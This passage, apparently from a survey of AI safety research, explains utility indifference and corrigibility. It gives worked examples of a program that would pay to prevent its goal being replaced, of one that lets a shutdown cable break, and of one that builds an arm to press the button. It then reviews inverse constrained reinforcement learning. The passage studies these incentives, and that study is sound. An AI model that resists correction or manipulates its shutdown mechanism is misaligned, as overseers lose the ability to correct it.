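is smallest, at about 1.47. This is above the best permitted action, so the program would take the forbidden one. Their experiments couldn't reveal this, because the environment rejected every forbidden action and none ever paid.

### Engineered indifference

Designers may also want a program to be indifferent to something. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system whose makers keep explosives beside it in case it turns against them. A system that preferred to survive would try to take control of the detonator, but one that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to do so.

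The same method works for changing a program's goal. By its original goal, a program expects a value of 10 from carrying on, but with probability p someone will press a button that gives it a replacement goal worth 4. Its expected value is

10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p,

so it would give up as much as 6 to prevent a change that was otherwise certain. Now add a compensation of 6 whenever the change happens. The expected value becomes 10(1 − p) + (4 + 6)p = 10, whatever p is. The program has no motive to prevent the change and none to cause it. The amount has to be exactly right, since a compensation of 8 would give 10 + 2p, and the program would then have a motive to get someone to press the button.

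Soares and colleagues proved that a program of this kind gives up no utility to alter the chance that its goal is replaced, or to preserve the means of replacing it. If the button works through a cable, and maintaining the cable would lower the program's utility by 0.01, the program won't maintain it, even if the replacement goal rates a broken cable at −90.

| | Original goal | Replacement goal | Compensation | Total if someone presses the button |
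|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the cable | 9.99 | 4 | 5.99 | 9.99 |
| Let it break | 10 | −90 | 100 | 10 |

The compensation grows to cover the damage, so the program lets the cable break rather than give up 0.01 to maintain it. A program that was averse to a broken cable, with a value of −5, would give up anything less than 5 to maintain it. In the paper's example, a program writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. The program has no motive to disable the button, but a motive not to disable it would be a stronger safeguard.

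The indifference can also create an unintended motive. Suppose the original goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the program only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and the compensation would raise the value after tails to 10 as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Armstrong had recommended making the change depend on something like a quantum measurement, partly to keep its probability constant.

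Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three goals for such methods. The first is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the program a motive to influence the event. The second is to make the program act as if the event could never happen, and the third is to switch its rewards as if it had not expected the switch. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design in which the program does have an incentive to protect the goal it will follow after someone presses the button, as long as there is some chance of that happening.

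### Inferring a prohibition from behaviour

Researchers who build a program know whether they masked an action or penalised it, but an observer who sees only the program's behaviour has to infer which they did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what an agent does, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the rules it obeys. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the second field.

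Different combinations of rewards and rules can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most methods therefore assume the rewards are known, and look for the smallest set of rules that best explains the behaviour the rewards don't. If an observer knows that working earns a program 5 and copying would earn it 20, and it always works, a rule against copying is a good explanation. If copying would earn it 2, the rewards already explain the behaviour, so the method won't infer a rule even if the program has one. As with the shopper who buys none, the refusal then shows only that the program values copying no more than working.

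Behaviour with some randomness would normally reveal more. If a program copies the list on 10 per cent of afternoons, the logit rule with noise of 2 implies that it values copying at about −4.39 relative to leaving it. But if it also had a rule against copying on more than 10 per cent of afternoons, any value from −4.39 upwards would lead to the same 10 per cent. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general result of this kind. When there are no rules, an observer with the right model of randomness can identify the rewards up to changes that never affect which behaviour is best, but this is no longer possible once a rule is holding the agent back.

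Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, show that a penalty may be unable to reproduce behaviour under such a rule. Suppose two programs, with no randomness except in their own choices, earn 5 and 8 respectively each time they copy the list. With a limit of 10 per cent, the best policy for both is to copy on exactly 10 per cent of afternoons. With a penalty instead, the first program would always copy if the penalty were below 5 and never copy if it were above 5. At exactly 5, copying 10 per cent of the time would be optimal, but so would every other frequency. The same is true of the second program at 8, so no single penalty makes the 10 per cent policy optimal for both. A penalty of 9 would stop both programs from copying at all, so the difference between the models matters more for limits than for absolute bans.

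Their solution is to observe several agents that obey the same rules but have different, unknown goals. If one agent copies on 2 per cent of afternoons and another on 10 per cent, and both obey the rules, then any mixture of their policies does too. The method permits a new program to use only such mixtures, so it excludes copying on 11 per cent of afternoons without establishing whether a rule forbade it or nobody wanted it. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution eventually stops reducing the program's performance if the observed agents behave optimally and their goals vary in the same way as those of the new program. A single agent may avoid an act just because it has no use for it, but an act that agents would avoid under every goal is probably forbidden.

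*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers one overall reward and then splits it into a part for the task and a part for rules that would apply to any task.

Even when a method correctly finds that an agent is following a rule, it may get the rule wrong. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods learn to avoid both the violation itself and every situation from which it has become unavoidable. Suppose the software in the accountant's office automatically copies any file she opens. She will never open the client list, so an observer may conclude that opening it is forbidden, even though she could open it safely in an office with different software. The paper suggests collecting behaviour under several sets of conditions and keeping only the prohibitions that appear in all of them.
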